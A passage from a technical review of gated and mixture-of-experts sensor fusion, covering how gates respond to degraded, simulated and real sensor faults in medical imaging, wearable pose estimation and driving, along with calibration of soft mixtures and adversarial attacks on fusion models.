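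Experts are likely to make the same mistakes when only one stream contains the necessary information. Tong and colleagues tested CLoE on BraTS-Africa, a set of 60 cases from African hospitals with lower-quality scanners. For the part of the tumour that takes up contrast dye, the Dice score was 54.6 with the contrast-enhanced scan alone, but between 20.6 and 28.3 with any one of the other three scans. If the experts for those three scans agree, they can outweigh the expert for the contrast-enhanced scan. CLoE also trains its experts to agree, which could spread errors among them, although each expert learns from the correct outlines too.

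With two scans, the gate always gives both experts a weight of 0.5, however bad one of them is, because the similarity of A to B is the same as that of B to A. With one scan, there is nothing to compare. The main test covers 15 combinations of scans, of which four have one scan and six have two, so the gate can assign unequal weights in only five. This gate would therefore not help a car with one camera expert and one LiDAR expert.

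The measured gains are small. On BraTS 2020, a larger set of scans, adding the gate and weighted fusion raised the average Dice score by 0.08 for the whole tumour, 0.13 for the tumour core and 0.41 for the part that takes up dye. A training loss from an earlier method, DC-Seg, had already raised these scores by 0.89, 1.77 and 2.55.

The African data are closer to real degradation than artificial noise is. On these data, CLoE's average score was 11.33% higher than RFNet's, an earlier method. But Tong and colleagues didn't test CLoE without its gate on these data, and they report no gate weights. The result also can't show whether the gate can detect a single bad stream, because all four types of scan came from weak scanners.

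### A fault detector before fusion

The last approach decides which streams to use before the model combines them. *M3F-UAV* (Gao, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that locates drones from colour images, depth maps, LiDAR and measurements of the radio channel between the drone and a base station. A separate network estimates each stream's reliability from its features. The system keeps the reliable streams and removes the failed ones, so each stream in effect gets a weight of 1 or 0.

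Rejecting a degraded stream turns it into a missing one, which is usually easier to handle. Gao and colleagues randomly remove streams while training the fusion network and report that the system remains robust when streams are missing. That result supports the fusion network, but it doesn't measure how often the detector removes the right stream. If the detector rejected every stream, the fusion network would have no input, and that would be a natural point to abstain.

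An all-or-nothing decision to keep or reject a stream can discard useful data. Palo and colleagues' hospital model, for example, did better with a very noisy ECG than with none. The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of streams. If a detector wrongly rejects 4% of healthy streams, and these errors are independent, about 15% of fault-free four-stream inputs lose at least one stream.

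Some faults don't show in any single stream. A LiDAR scan that arrives half a second late has the same kind of features as one that arrives on time, so a detector that checks each stream separately would probably accept it. A detector also needs examples of failures to learn from, which designers usually have to simulate.

### The five signals compared

| Signal | Source | Evidence | Main weakness |
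|---|---|---|---|
| Measured signal quality | Shah and colleagues | Routing changed with noisy and masked data, but they report no weights by severity | Slow drift can pass for a good signal |
| Predicted uncertainty | Zhu and colleagues | Correlation of −0.87 with severity, for noise and missing data together | The test used the same kinds of corruption as training |
| Confidence in the right answer | Zheng and colleagues | AUROC rose by 0.011 and 0.030, with missing streams only | All chosen experts have the same target |
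| Agreement among experts | Tong and colleagues | Dice rose by 0.08 to 0.41 with missing scans; no weights by severity | It fails when the majority is wrong and can't choose between two experts |
| Separate fault detector | Gao and colleagues | The fusion network is robust to missing streams | It discards any useful data left in a degraded stream |

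## Does training on simulated faults teach a gate to recognise real ones?

Recordings of failing sensors are rare, and recordings with the bad readings labelled are rarer. Designers therefore usually use a program to damage good data and label the readings it damages. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2025) built a simulator for this reason in *MagShield*, a study of body-worn motion sensors near magnets and electronics. A gate trained on simulated faults may learn the regularities of the simulator instead of the signs of a bad sensor.

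The most detailed test so far is a pose study by Guo and colleagues, which estimates leg movements from an earbud and two insoles. The study trained its gates on simulated faults, but the insoles also had a real fault.

### One earbud and two insoles

The 35 recordings of one person, made on a single day, total 46 minutes and include walking, turning, squatting and reaching. The earbud measures the head's orientation, acceleration and speed of rotation, while each insole measures only orientation and acceleration. The reference poses are also estimates, from a network that infers body pose from video. The error is the average distance between predicted and reference joint positions, after shifting, rotating and scaling each recording's prediction as a whole to fit the reference. Always predicting the average pose gives an error of 105.5 mm.

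The team first used these recordings in a pilot. *One Sensor, Whole Body* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported that adding the insoles to the earbud raised the error from 79.0 to 95.8 mm, and attributed the increase to the insoles' orientation readings. When the team corrected its own software for reading the insole data, the error fell to 80.3 mm. The software error was a real fault that nobody had simulated, and people rather than a network found it.

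The orientation readings were still a problem after the correction. Adding only the feet's acceleration to the earbud data lowered the error from 79.0 to 66.6 mm. Adding only their orientation raised it to 83.9 mm, although that increase could be chance (p = 0.054). Adding both gave an error of 80.3 mm, so the orientation cancelled the whole benefit of the acceleration.

A gate with one weight per sensor can't solve this, because it has to keep or reject both kinds of data together. This helps explain why such gates did no better than static weights. The most successful design, the channel gate, has a separate weight for each kind of data from each sensor:

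weighted features = σ(z) × features

The score z comes from about the last 0.3 seconds of data, and σ is the sigmoid function. These gates are related to a classic mixture of experts, but they weight features instead of finished predictions, and the weights don't have to add up to one.

Guo and colleagues trained the network in two stages. They first computed artificial sensor readings from existing motion-capture recordings and added bias, drift and dropouts. An extra loss trained the gates to identify the corrupted channels. They then fine-tuned the network on real sensor recordings without this loss, so the gates learned only from the error in the predicted pose.

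### Why one reading can't reveal a constant bias

A biased orientation sensor delivers smooth, plausible data. Zuo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer IMU Calibrator*, write a motion sensor's orientation reading as a product of three rotations:

reading = drift × true orientation of the bone × mounting offset

The mounting offset is the angle at which the sensor sits on the body. All three rotations on the right are unknown, so many combinations fit the same reading equally well.

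Suppose an insole sensor reads 20° toe-up. The person could have just put a heel down, or the foot could be flat on the floor with the sensor misaligned by 20°. If the reading returns to 20° over several steps whenever the foot should be flat, misalignment becomes more likely. But at 30 readings a second, a 0.3-second window holds only about nine readings, usually less than one step.

Slow drift is just as hard to detect, because over such a short window a drifting sensor looks the same as a slowly turning foot. A dropout is easier to detect because in this study it replaces the readings with zeros.

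### A habit, not a measurement

On clean recordings, the channel gate's weights for foot orientation were 0.41 and 0.15, while every other weight was above 0.99. The gate gave low weights to the data that the other experiments showed to be harmful, even though nobody had labelled them as bad in the real recordings.

But after pretraining, the gate already gave foot orientation a weight of about 0.65 on simulated recordings without faults. In the simulator, bias and drift affect only orientation, so a gate can do well there by always discounting orientation somewhat. Fine-tuning on real data then lowered both weights and made them unequal.

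The gate's weights hardly changed as the bias grew, although they should have fallen if the gate measured bias. The error still rose only from 71.2 to 77.8 mm as the added bias went from 5° to 40°, because the network already relied little on the foot orientation readings. Guo and colleagues describe this defence as a learned prior, meaning that the network discounts foot orientation whatever the current readings are.

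Adding bias to the real recordings used for fine-tuning lowered the weights further, to 0.21 and 0.11. The weights were almost the same, 0.21 and 0.10, when that network received clean data, so the gate had learned to assign lower weights in general, not to recognise the bias. Adding bias during fine-tuning may not have reduced the error much either. One copy fine-tuned with a 20° bias had an error of 75.0 mm when tested at that level, while a copy fine-tuned without added bias had an error of 74.6 mm at 30°.

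Discarding orientation readings is useful with these insoles, but the gate would presumably also discard accurate readings from better insoles until someone retrained it.

The time window still reduced error. Under a 20° bias, the error was 77.8 mm for the gate with a window and 92.7 mm for a channel gate that used only the current reading. The gate without a window gave foot orientation weights of 0.83 and 0.61. Guo and colleagues conclude that bias is identifiable from the sequence of readings. Since the finished gate barely responds to the amount of bias, the window may mainly help it learn its weighting during training.

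During dropouts, by contrast, the foot-acceleration weights fell within each burst and recovered afterwards. The gate therefore detected a fault during use, but the fault was missing data. The heart-rate gates showed the same pattern, reacting to a missing sensor but hardly at all to a noisy one.

### How much did the simulated faults help?

Training on simulated faults helped little without a gate. When Guo and colleagues trained an ungated network on them, its error rose from 86.6 to 102.2 mm on clean data and from 94.1 to 108.3 mm during dropouts. The error fell only under bias, from 100.5 to 97.5 mm, and in that test the fine-tuning data also contained bias.

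The channel gate also learned something from the labels on simulated faults that it had not learned from the error in the final pose. In a single training run without the extra loss, its orientation weights never closed, and its error under a 20° bias was 86.5 mm, compared with 75.0 mm for the same design with the labels.

On clean data, however, the two versions were almost equal, at 71.7 mm without the labels and 71.1 mm with them. The version without the labels never refused the orientation readings, so refusing them can't be the main source of the channel gate's large advantage on clean data. Most of that advantage must come from some other part of the channel-level design.

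A comparison with other models supports this. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned HMD-Poser, a larger network designed for virtual-reality headsets, on their recordings. The table gives errors in millimetres from one training run per model. The bias is 30°, and all faults are in the foot sensors.

| Model | Clean | Bias | Drift | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMD-Poser | 64.4 | 80.4 | 67.8 | 74.2 |
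| HMD-Poser, trained on simulated faults | 76.2 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 78.1 |
| No gate | 85.0 | 100.0 | 86.4 | 93.1 |
| Static weights, one per sensor | 83.4 | 87.0 | 83.3 | 85.1 |
| Channel gate | 71.1 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 74.3 |

The channel gate beat static weights by 12.3 mm on clean data and by 12.4 mm under bias. Bias raised both models' errors by about the same amount, 3.5 mm for the gate and 3.6 mm for static weights, so the gate was no more robust on this measure. However, the gate benefited more from the foot sensors on clean data, so the fault could have hurt it more. Drift hardly harmed any of the models, so the drift column mostly measures accuracy on clean data a second time.

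The channel gate also outperformed Guo and colleagues' other fusion models on average across three training runs, but that doesn't show that it did so because it recomputed the weights for each input. Under bias, fixed weights for each kind of data might do as well, since the gate's weights barely changed.

HMD-Poser was more accurate than the channel gate on clean data, and the two didn't differ significantly under bias or dropout. HMD-Poser was trained on a larger set of motion recordings, but Guo and colleagues had to leave its position inputs empty, which put it at a disadvantage. Its error rose by about 16 mm under bias. Training it on simulated faults reduced that rise to 5.9 mm but increased its error in every column, so the smaller rise was not an improvement. The channel gate's practical advantages are that it has 37% fewer parameters and runs 4.6 times as fast on an ordinary processor.

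### A test with the real fault

The insoles' real mounting offsets ranged from 9° to 46°. In the tests above, Guo and colleagues first corrected each recording for these offsets, using poses estimated from the cameras. A person out walking with earbuds and insoles has no cameras, so the offsets can't be corrected this way.

Without the correction, the earbud alone had an error of 105.5 mm, no better than predicting the average pose. An ungated model with all three sensors reached 103.2 mm, and the channel gate reached 94.0 mm in a single run. The gate thus cut the ungated model's error by about 9 mm under the real, uncorrected fault, but its error was still 15 mm higher than that of the earbud alone with the correction.

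Part of the difficulty is that the earbud was also uncorrected, so the gate could move weight away from the foot sensors but had no reliable sensor to move it to. A simpler correction, fitted once while the person stood with arms outstretched, made the ungated model worse than no correction (116.7 mm). Guo and colleagues regard the need for cameras as the main obstacle to using the system outside the laboratory.

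### Faults outside the training set

A simulator can include only the faults its designers think of. Brandt and colleagues cite a classification that sorts faults in eight common types of sensor into five categories: bias, drift, scaling, noise and hard faults. Guo and colleagues' simulator covers bias, drift and, through its dropouts, one kind of hard fault, but it leaves out scaling and noise.

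Guo and colleagues tested the trained network on several kinds of fault that were missing from its training. The gates didn't react to scaling errors, mistimed readings, or bursts of old readings, but the rest of the network handled them. Random noise in the accelerometers was more serious. It harmed the gated model more than the ungated one (143 mm against 118 mm), and both did worse than predicting the average pose.

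The gate made this fault worse because it had learned to rely more on acceleration than on orientation. Guo and colleagues write that this kind of learning concentrates risk in the channels a gate relies on most. An ungated model spreads its reliance more evenly, so it loses less when the best channel fails.

The gate responded better to dropouts in the earbud. Its weight on head orientation fell from 0.99 to 0.64 during them, even though the training data contained no faults in that sensor. This may help explain why the gated model had a lower error in that test (79.3 mm) than the simple network that permanently excludes foot orientation (92.9 mm). Under every foot fault, however, the simple network's error stays between 66.6 and 67.6 mm.

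Anyone who knows in advance which data will be bad can therefore leave them out. The case for a gate is that it may also help with failures nobody expected. The earbud test supports this for a familiar kind of fault, a block of zeros, in an unfamiliar place. However, the gate's reaction may not account for all of the 13.6 mm difference, because the gated model still received some foot orientation data that the fixed rule discarded.

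Training on simulated faults can sometimes help a model handle faults that weren't simulated. Brandt and colleagues describe an earlier method that hid parts of the sensor data during pretraining in ways that imitate common faults, and the features it learned also worked on fault types it hadn't encountered. Training on a wider range of simulated faults might have helped with the noisy accelerometers, but Guo and colleagues' test shows that a gate trained on only a few faults can do harm when a different one occurs.

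### Correcting the fault instead

Zuo and colleagues provide better evidence that a network can learn about real bias from simulated bias. Their network, TIC, estimates each sensor's drift and mounting offset and removes them from the readings, rather than weighting the sensors. For training, they applied random drifts and offsets to simulated and real motion data. They then tested TIC on five people who each wore six sensors for an hour, with optical markers recording the true orientations.

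The average orientation error without TIC was 49.98°, even though everyone had calibrated their sensors at the start. TIC reduced this to 15.20°. On a separate set of recordings from phones, watches and earbuds, it reduced the error less, from 23.61° to 18.95°.

TIC has two advantages over the pose study's gate. It uses 8.5 seconds of data instead of about 0.3, and it compares six sensors on different parts of the body. Over several seconds of varied movement, the true orientation keeps changing while the offset stays almost the same, so wrong guesses about the offset soon imply impossible poses. TIC also counts how many different orientations a sensor has passed through and leaves its calibration unchanged when there are too few, as may happen when someone sits at a desk. A longer window might let a gate measure bias too, although an earbud and two insoles would give it less information.

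Shao and colleagues' system combines a correction network with something like a gate. Magnetic interference makes a sensor misjudge which way it is facing, and the network estimates that error from the way all six sensors move. A hand-written rule controls how much of the correction to apply:

w rises by 0.05 if any sensor's magnetic reading looks disturbed, and falls by 0.05 if none does

The program keeps w between 0 and 1, so a full change takes 20 updates. This slows the system's response but prevents it from jumping back and forth.

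The network learned only from simulated interference. On about 70 minutes of real recordings from five people near magnetic disturbances, a standard method had an average joint-angle error of 24.65°. A rule that detects disturbances by comparing neighbouring sensors lowered this to 23.20°, and adding the network lowered it to 20.23°. Shao and colleagues had simulated magnets in a virtual room to make the training data realistic, but replacing this with a crude random error in the sensor's heading worked almost as well (20.53°). Here the simulation had to produce the right kind of error, but the error's exact physical cause mattered little.

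### Would real faults rank the models the same way?

The pose study also uses simulated faults to rank models by robustness, and the ranking could change with real faults. Researchers have tested this more thoroughly for cameras, where real fog, snow and darkness are easier to record.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared how well various networks labelled street scenes in artificially corrupted images and in photographs taken in bad conditions. Averaged over all the corruptions, a network's score on the artificial images correlated well with its score on the real ones, at 0.759. For individual conditions, the correlation ranged from strong to weak:

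| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Appearance was a poor guide to how well a simulation would work. The artificial snow gave the best match even though it looked different from real snow. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog (0.680) better than artificial fog did.

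A poor simulation can make the worse of two systems look better. Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026), in *Failure or Drift?*, tested DPVO and DROID-SLAM, two networks that work out a camera's path from its video. DROID-SLAM's error was about 18 metres smaller than DPVO's in simulated rain and about 16 metres smaller on a real rainy drive. DROID-SLAM also did better both in simulated fog and on a real winter drive. When evening light was simulated by changing brightness and contrast, DROID-SLAM's error was 5.5 metres smaller, but on the real evening drive DPVO's was almost 11 metres smaller.

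Each real condition was recorded on a single drive along a different route, so the route may explain some of the reversal. Thomas and colleagues also point to effects that the simulation left out, such as headlights, uneven lighting and the camera's automatic exposure. Simulated insole faults may also differ from real ones, since a simulator can rotate every reading by a constant 20° but a real insole may shift inside the shoe with each step.

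## Why can the final decision be wrong even when the gate responds?

A gate can cut off the degraded sensor and the model can still give a wrong answer, because other parts of the network have to turn the remaining inputs into a prediction and can do so incorrectly.

### A weak surviving expert

In the heart-rate study by Krishnan and Janakiraman, the gate that received a signal-quality index correctly gave the optical sensor (PPG) 98.5% of the weight when the ECG was missing. The gated model's average error was still 4.36 beats per minute, compared with 1.47 on the same windows for a model trained on the PPG alone.

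Krishnan and Janakiraman suggest that the PPG expert was undertrained. When both sensors were working, this gate gave the ECG more than 97% of the weight, so the PPG expert received a very weak training signal. It probably learned mostly from the windows where the ECG was missing, which were only about 44 of the 792 used in training. The network that turns the blended features into a heart rate would also have had little practice with PPG features. The explanation fits the result when the PPG was missing instead, where the same gate had an error of 1.56, close to the 1.48 of a model trained on the ECG alone. Krishnan and Janakiraman call the explanation plausible rather than established, because they didn't measure the gradients or try a more balanced training scheme.

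The gate without the index gave the ECG all the weight when the PPG was missing, yet the model's error averaged 3.85, with a standard deviation of 5.54 over five training runs. Four runs with errors between 1 and 1.5 and one with an error of about 14 would produce those figures, and 14 is roughly the error from always guessing the average heart rate. If that is what happened, the gate in one run put all its weight on a working sensor whose expert had learned almost nothing.

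Before using a model, engineers can look for a weak fallback by forcing all the weight onto each expert in turn. They won't find the problem by checking the gate's weights, because those were correct in this case.

### Layers that have never met a closed gate

The motion-capture network did badly when Guo and colleagues used the true fault labels to shut off input from both feet for whole recordings, because it had trained only with short dropouts. The table compares its errors in that test with its errors when using its learned gate, both in millimetres.

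| Fault in the foot data | Learned gate | True fault labels |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation bias | 94.3 | 132.9 |
| Drift | 84.7 | 141.1 |
| Dropout | 86.3 | 97.9 |

Perfect knowledge of the fault made every result worse. The network still had data from the earbud, and a simpler model trained on the earbud alone had an error of 79.0 mm, so a lack of information can't explain this. Under bias and drift, the masked network did worse than a control that received only zeros (116.4 mm).

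The error seems to arise after the gate. Suppose a later layer estimates a knee's bend by adding 30° inferred from the head to 30° inferred from the feet. If the foot gates close, the estimate drops from 60° to 30° unless the layer has learned to compensate.

Guo and colleagues also tried a hard fallback, which switched the system completely when the gate detected a fault. It took longer to recover and was less accurate than keeping the soft weights, so they recommend soft weighting. That advice may apply only to networks trained with soft weights. MoME, the car detector with hard routing, switched successfully between decoders, but Park and colleagues had trained each decoder to work with its own set of sensors.

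The rest of the network therefore needs to be trained with the gate closed as far and for as long as it may close in use. The usual way to do this is to remove streams at random during training, but that didn't help much here. It lowered the ungated model's error during dropouts from 94.1 to 92.8 mm and raised its error on clean data from 86.6 to 88.7 mm.

### Bad features that have already spread

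Many car detectors combine camera and LiDAR features in one shared map of the surroundings, and a final network looks for objects in that map. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, March 2026) calls it "feature leakage" when one sensor's corrupted features distort the map. If a cell of the map contains the value 8, made up of 5 from the camera and 3 from the LiDAR, a gate that acts on the map can only scale the 8 and can't remove the camera's 5.

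Comparing bad images with no images is one way to measure the damage. Dong and colleagues ran several detectors once with all six camera images darkened and once with all six removed, leaving the LiDAR intact both times. The scores are mAP.

| Detector | Clean data | Very dark images | No images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 69.2 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 55.4 | 62.0 |
| MoME | 72.1 | 44.6 | 63.8 |
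| BEVFusion with Dong and colleagues' remedy | 69.5 | 63.2 | 63.8 |

The first three detectors would have done better without the dark images. MoME lost the most, although its router could have sent every query to the LiDAR decoder. Dong and colleagues don't report which decoders the router chose, but Park and colleagues trained it only on missing sensors, so it probably treated the dark images as usable.

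The remedy is a small network, the Post Fusion Stabilizer, which sits between the shared map and the final network. The original detector stays unchanged. The stabiliser works in three steps:

1. It rescales the features to correct changes that affect the whole map, such as those caused by darkness.
2. It estimates a reliability between 0 and 1 for each cell. During training, the target is the share of LiDAR points that survive the simulated fault, so a cell that keeps 3 of its 12 points has a target of 0.25.
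3. Two small experts compute a correction, and a gate sets how much of it to add to each cell.

The result is

output = rescaled features + gate × correction

The output starts from the rescaled features, which are not multiplied by the reliability map. The map therefore guides the correction but does not block any features, so a corrupted feature stays in the output unless the correction happens to cancel it.

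With dark images, the stabiliser raised BEVFusion's score almost to its score without images. In simulated fog, which was not among the training faults, it raised the score from 54.1 to 67.9. It helped less with LiDAR faults. The score rose only from 12.1 to 17.5 with most of the laser beams removed, and from 46.8 to 47.5 with the LiDAR misaligned. On 200 frames from the team's own car, without further training, the stabiliser raised the score from 32.9 to 35.3 by day and from 24.1 to 29.2 at night. It added about 8% to BEVFusion's running time.

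These gains are in mAP. Dong and colleagues also report NDS, a broader driving score, but that comparison may contain an error, because NDS rises from 59.7 to 71.2 on clean data while mAP barely changes.

### Confident experts and miscalibrated blends

Some systems weight each expert by its confidence, which helps only if a failing expert becomes less confident. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) tested this on two systems that combine text with tabular data. When the text failed in the first system, plain fusion and confidence-based weights both had an error of 0.450, because the failed channel stayed confident. A gate based on a separate measure of competence reduced the error to 0.309, close to the 0.294 of the best single channel. When the text failed in the second system, the competence gate did not help. Its error was 0.482, compared with 0.480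 for plain fusion and 0.345 for the best single channel.

*Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift* (Wong, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibrating every expert can be enough with hard routing but not with soft gating.

With hard routing, the model's confidence is that of the chosen expert. Suppose that, on the inputs the gate sends them, the camera and LiDAR experts are each right 80% of the time when they report 80% confidence. If the gate then starts choosing the LiDAR expert more often, the model's predictions made with 80% confidence are still right 80% of the time, as long as each expert stays as accurate as before at each level of confidence. A sensor fault can easily break this condition. If fog makes the camera expert right only half the time when it reports 80% confidence, the model is overconfident in those predictions whenever the gate picks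 that expert.

With soft gating, a blend of calibrated experts can be miscalibrated even before conditions change. Suppose two experts estimate the probability that a pedestrian is ahead, the gate always weights them equally, and the four situations in the table are equally common.

| Camera expert | LiDAR expert | Blend | How often a pedestrian is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
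| 90% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| 50% | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |

When the camera expert predicts a 90% chance of a pedestrian, one is there 100% of the time in one situation and 80% in another, which averages 90%. When it predicts 50%, the rates are 80% and 20%, which average 50%. The camera expert is therefore perfectly calibrated, and so is the LiDAR expert. But the blend of their predictions is wrong in every row. Its average over all four rows is right (70%), and Wong and colleagues prove that calibrated experts guarantee only that the blend is right on average overall.

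A blend that is calibrated in training can also lose its calibration later. Suppose it gives a probability of 70% in two kinds of situation that are equally common in training, and is right 80% of the time in one and 60% in the other. The errors cancel, so it is right 70% of the time overall. If the second kind later makes up 90% of these cases, the blend will be right only 62% of the time. Wong and colleagues prove that a soft mixture stays calibrated under every such change in how common the situations are only if its probability is correct for each combination of gate weights and expert predictions separately.

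Their fix is to train the whole mixture on a harder version of its own data. Each example i in a training batch gets the weight

qᵢ = exp(ηLᵢ) / (exp(ηL₁) + exp(ηL₂) + … + exp(ηLₙ))

where Lᵢ is the blend's loss on that example and η sets the strength of the effect. With η = 1 and two examples with losses of 0.1 and 2, the weights are 0.13 and 0.87. Training then concentrates on the cases where the blend is worst, which should include those where its errors used to cancel. A "filtered" version adds this extra weight only where the blend does worse than its best expert or the experts disagree strongly.

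Wong and colleagues tested mixtures of four experts on small photographs, including 327 ambiguous ones that people had often labelled differently. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, all photos | Calibration error, all photos | Accuracy, ambiguous photos | Calibration error, ambiguous photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
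| Single network | 92.2 | 5.4 | 64.8 | 27.6 |
| Soft mixture | 92.0 | 5.5 | 63.7 | 28.1 |
| Soft mixture, each expert calibrated | 92.0 | 4.9 | 63.7 | 26.2 |
| Soft mixture, reweighted training | 90.4 | 9.0 | 61.2 | 7.4 |
| Soft mixture, filtered reweighting | 91.0 | 1.3 | 62.4 | 12.2 |

Calibrating the experts separately hardly helped, while both kinds of reweighting greatly reduced the calibration error on ambiguous photos but slightly lowered accuracy. Full reweighting made calibration worse across the full set of photos, so the filtered version looks like the better compromise. On a set of online comments, both kinds of reweighting cut the calibration error for comments that mention demographic groups from about 11% to 4% with no loss of accuracy.

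The experiments don't show that soft gating caused the poor calibration on ambiguous photos, because a single network with no gate was calibrated just as badly. All the experts also received features from the same image, so the experiments didn't test whether the fix would help when a sensor fails.

### Sensors that fail together

A second sensor is most useful if it fails at different times from the first. If a camera and a LiDAR each fail 1% of the time, independently, both fail together 0.01% of the time. If fog disables both 0.5% of the time, joint failures are at least 50 times as common as they would be if the sensors failed independently. A gate can't solve this by moving weight from one sensor to the other, and a softmax gate can't lower both weights at once.

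Bad weather doesn't always affect both sensors. Dong and colleagues list scores for detectors that use only one sensor, in simulated weather:

| Detector | Strong sunlight | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer, camera only | 41.7 | 32.8 | 5.7 |
| CenterPoint, LiDAR only | 54.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |

The simulated snow ruined the camera-only detector but didn't harm the LiDAR-only one, so a gate could shift weight to the LiDAR. The fog lowered both detectors' scores by about ten points compared with sunlight. It wasn't thick enough to disable either sensor, and detectors that used both sensors still scored between 53 and 68. These results therefore can't show what a gate does when every stream is useless.

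Training data rarely include realistic examples of both inputs being degraded at once. Dong and colleagues corrupted the camera and the LiDAR independently, each with a probability of 30%, so both were corrupted in only 9% of examples. Even in those examples, the program chose the two faults separately, whereas real fog affects both sensors in related ways. In the heart-rate study, half of the windows had noise in both signals, but the simulator again added it independently, whereas a person who starts running shakes both sensors at the same moment.

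Shared equipment can also make sensors fail together. Guo and colleagues' two insoles send their data through one base station and use the same clock. A timing error there would shift the data from both feet equally, so the insoles would still agree. A gate that gives more weight to sensors that agree could then favor both faulty streams over the healthy earbud.

### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can choose the most harmful fault while keeping the data looking normal. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022), Yang, Lin and colleagues studied models with three inputs, one of which an attacker could change slightly. The attacker knew the whole model, including any defence. One task was to detect cars from a camera image and two depth maps, one from LiDAR and one from a stereo camera. The table gives average precision.

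| Model | No attack | Camera attacked | LiDAR attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fusion | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Gated fusion, trained on attacks | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Yang and colleagues' defence | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Model trained without the attacked input | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

Attacking one input hurt plain fusion even though the other two were intact. An ordinary gate trained on attacked examples helped a lot, but its score still fell by 36% to 53%, depending on which input was attacked.

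The defence is a kind of mixture of experts. Three of its experts each leave out one input, and a fourth uses all three. A network trained to find the odd one out compares the inputs and estimates the probability that each has been altered, or that none has. These four probabilities are the experts' weights. Because the first three experts are each trained without one input, the model also avoids the problem of later layers that were never trained with a closed gate.

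The method depends on overlap between the inputs. In the driving data, the network identified the attacked input 94% to 98% of the time. In kitchen videos with pictures, motion and sound, where the inputs have less in common, it succeeded 73% to 89% of the time and wrongly flagged an input as attacked in 33% of unaltered clips. Its accuracy at naming the action fell from 31.4% to between 16.8% and 22.1% under attack, while the accuracy of plain fusion fell to zero.

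Yang and colleagues assume that only one input is bad, and they need at least three inputs to identify it. With two, a disagreement shows that one is wrong but not which. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026), Zhou, Wu and colleagues examined five models that use only a camera and radar. Their attacker didn't know how the models worked and could either blur or distort the camera images or falsify the radar data.

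One of the models estimates distances with gated fusion. Its average error rose from 2.04 to 10.53 under the strongest Gaussian blur, but no radar attack raised it above 2.31. The gate offered no visible protection against bad images, and the model's error grew by a larger factor than that of the two other distance models. Zhou and colleagues didn't test a radar-only model, so it isn't clear how much better the gated model could have done by ignoring the camera.

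They attribute the difference to the models' heavy reliance on the camera. The object detectors, for example, first propose objects from the images and then keep only the radar points that match. This filter removes false radar points when the images are good, but it could discard correct ones when the images are bad. Camera attacks may also harm object detection more than Zhou and colleagues measured, because they attacked only the front camera. Under most of the strong camera attacks, the score of CRN, one of the two detectors, fell from 0.473 to about 0.35 and then levelled off, probably because the other cameras were still working.

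The final decision can also be wrong when the sensors agree, because an attack can deceive them together. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) simulated camera and LiDAR data containing the same nonexistent object, without attacking real sensors. The altered data deceived a fusion model in 85.5% of attempts over 400 driving scenes. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2021 attack that fooled both sensors with a physical object, and a 2024 study that extended the idea to camera, LiDAR and radar together.

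Cars that share sensor data have a related problem, because a sender may be malicious. *GLST* (2026) computes three trust scores for each sender and uses their weighted sum to reduce a suspicious sender's influence before its features enter the shared map, which limits how much bad data reaches the map. It uses soft weights instead of outright rejection to keep useful data from senders that are only partly reliable. However, high scores can offset a low one in the sum, which can help an attacker. With equal weights, for example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 still average 0.63.

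An attacker who can alter a model's input can also influence the gate. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) added sparse layers of experts to image classifiers. These layers made little difference to robustness with ordinary training, but with adversarial training (training on attacked images), a single expert layer deep in the network made the classifier more robust without lowering its accuracy on clean images.

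The gate didn't always choose the most robust expert. In three of the five model sizes tested with one balancing loss, some experts alone withstood attacks better than the full gated model. The best reached about 25% accuracy under attack, up to 7.5 percentage points more than a network with no expert layer. On clean images, the gate generally did at least as well as any fixed expert. Pavlitska and colleagues don't state whether they recomputed the attacks for each expert. If they didn't, the single experts had an easier test.

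*Divided We Fall* (2025) trains the gate and experts together on clean and attacked images, then tests them with attacks designed against the whole mixture. A defence needs this kind of test because an attack designed against one expert could miss a weakness in the gate.

### What a planner or alarm needs to receive

Suppose a car's camera gives a distance of 60 metres, its radar gives 40, and the fused answer is 42.4. A planner that receives only the last number can't tell that the sensors disagree. It needs the separate estimates too, with their uncertainties. Zhou and colleagues propose measuring disagreement as

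disagreement = |camera distance − radar distance| / (camera uncertainty + radar uncertainty)

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. If the uncertainties are 4 metres and 1 metre, the disagreement is 20/5 = 4. If the camera had given 44 metres, it would be 0.8, which the uncertainties could easily explain.

Zhou and colleagues suggest identifying which sensor is wrong by predicting the current scene from earlier ones and the car's own movement. If the prediction puts the car ahead about 41 metres away, the camera is more likely to be wrong. This would work best for sudden faults, because a slow drift could also affect the earlier scenes, and the prediction would then drift with the sensor.

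Gate weights can't replace this information. Zhou and colleagues' proposed gate uses softmax, so its weights would be the same with two good sensors as with two equally bad ones. The planner also needs a measure of trust that can fall for all sensors at once, and an explicit signal that no usable answer exists. In a scene with many objects, one overall score may be too coarse. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) estimates trust separately for each data source and each tracked object, so a planner could distrust one object without discarding the rest. Zhou and colleagues present their scheme as a design for future work and didn't test it.

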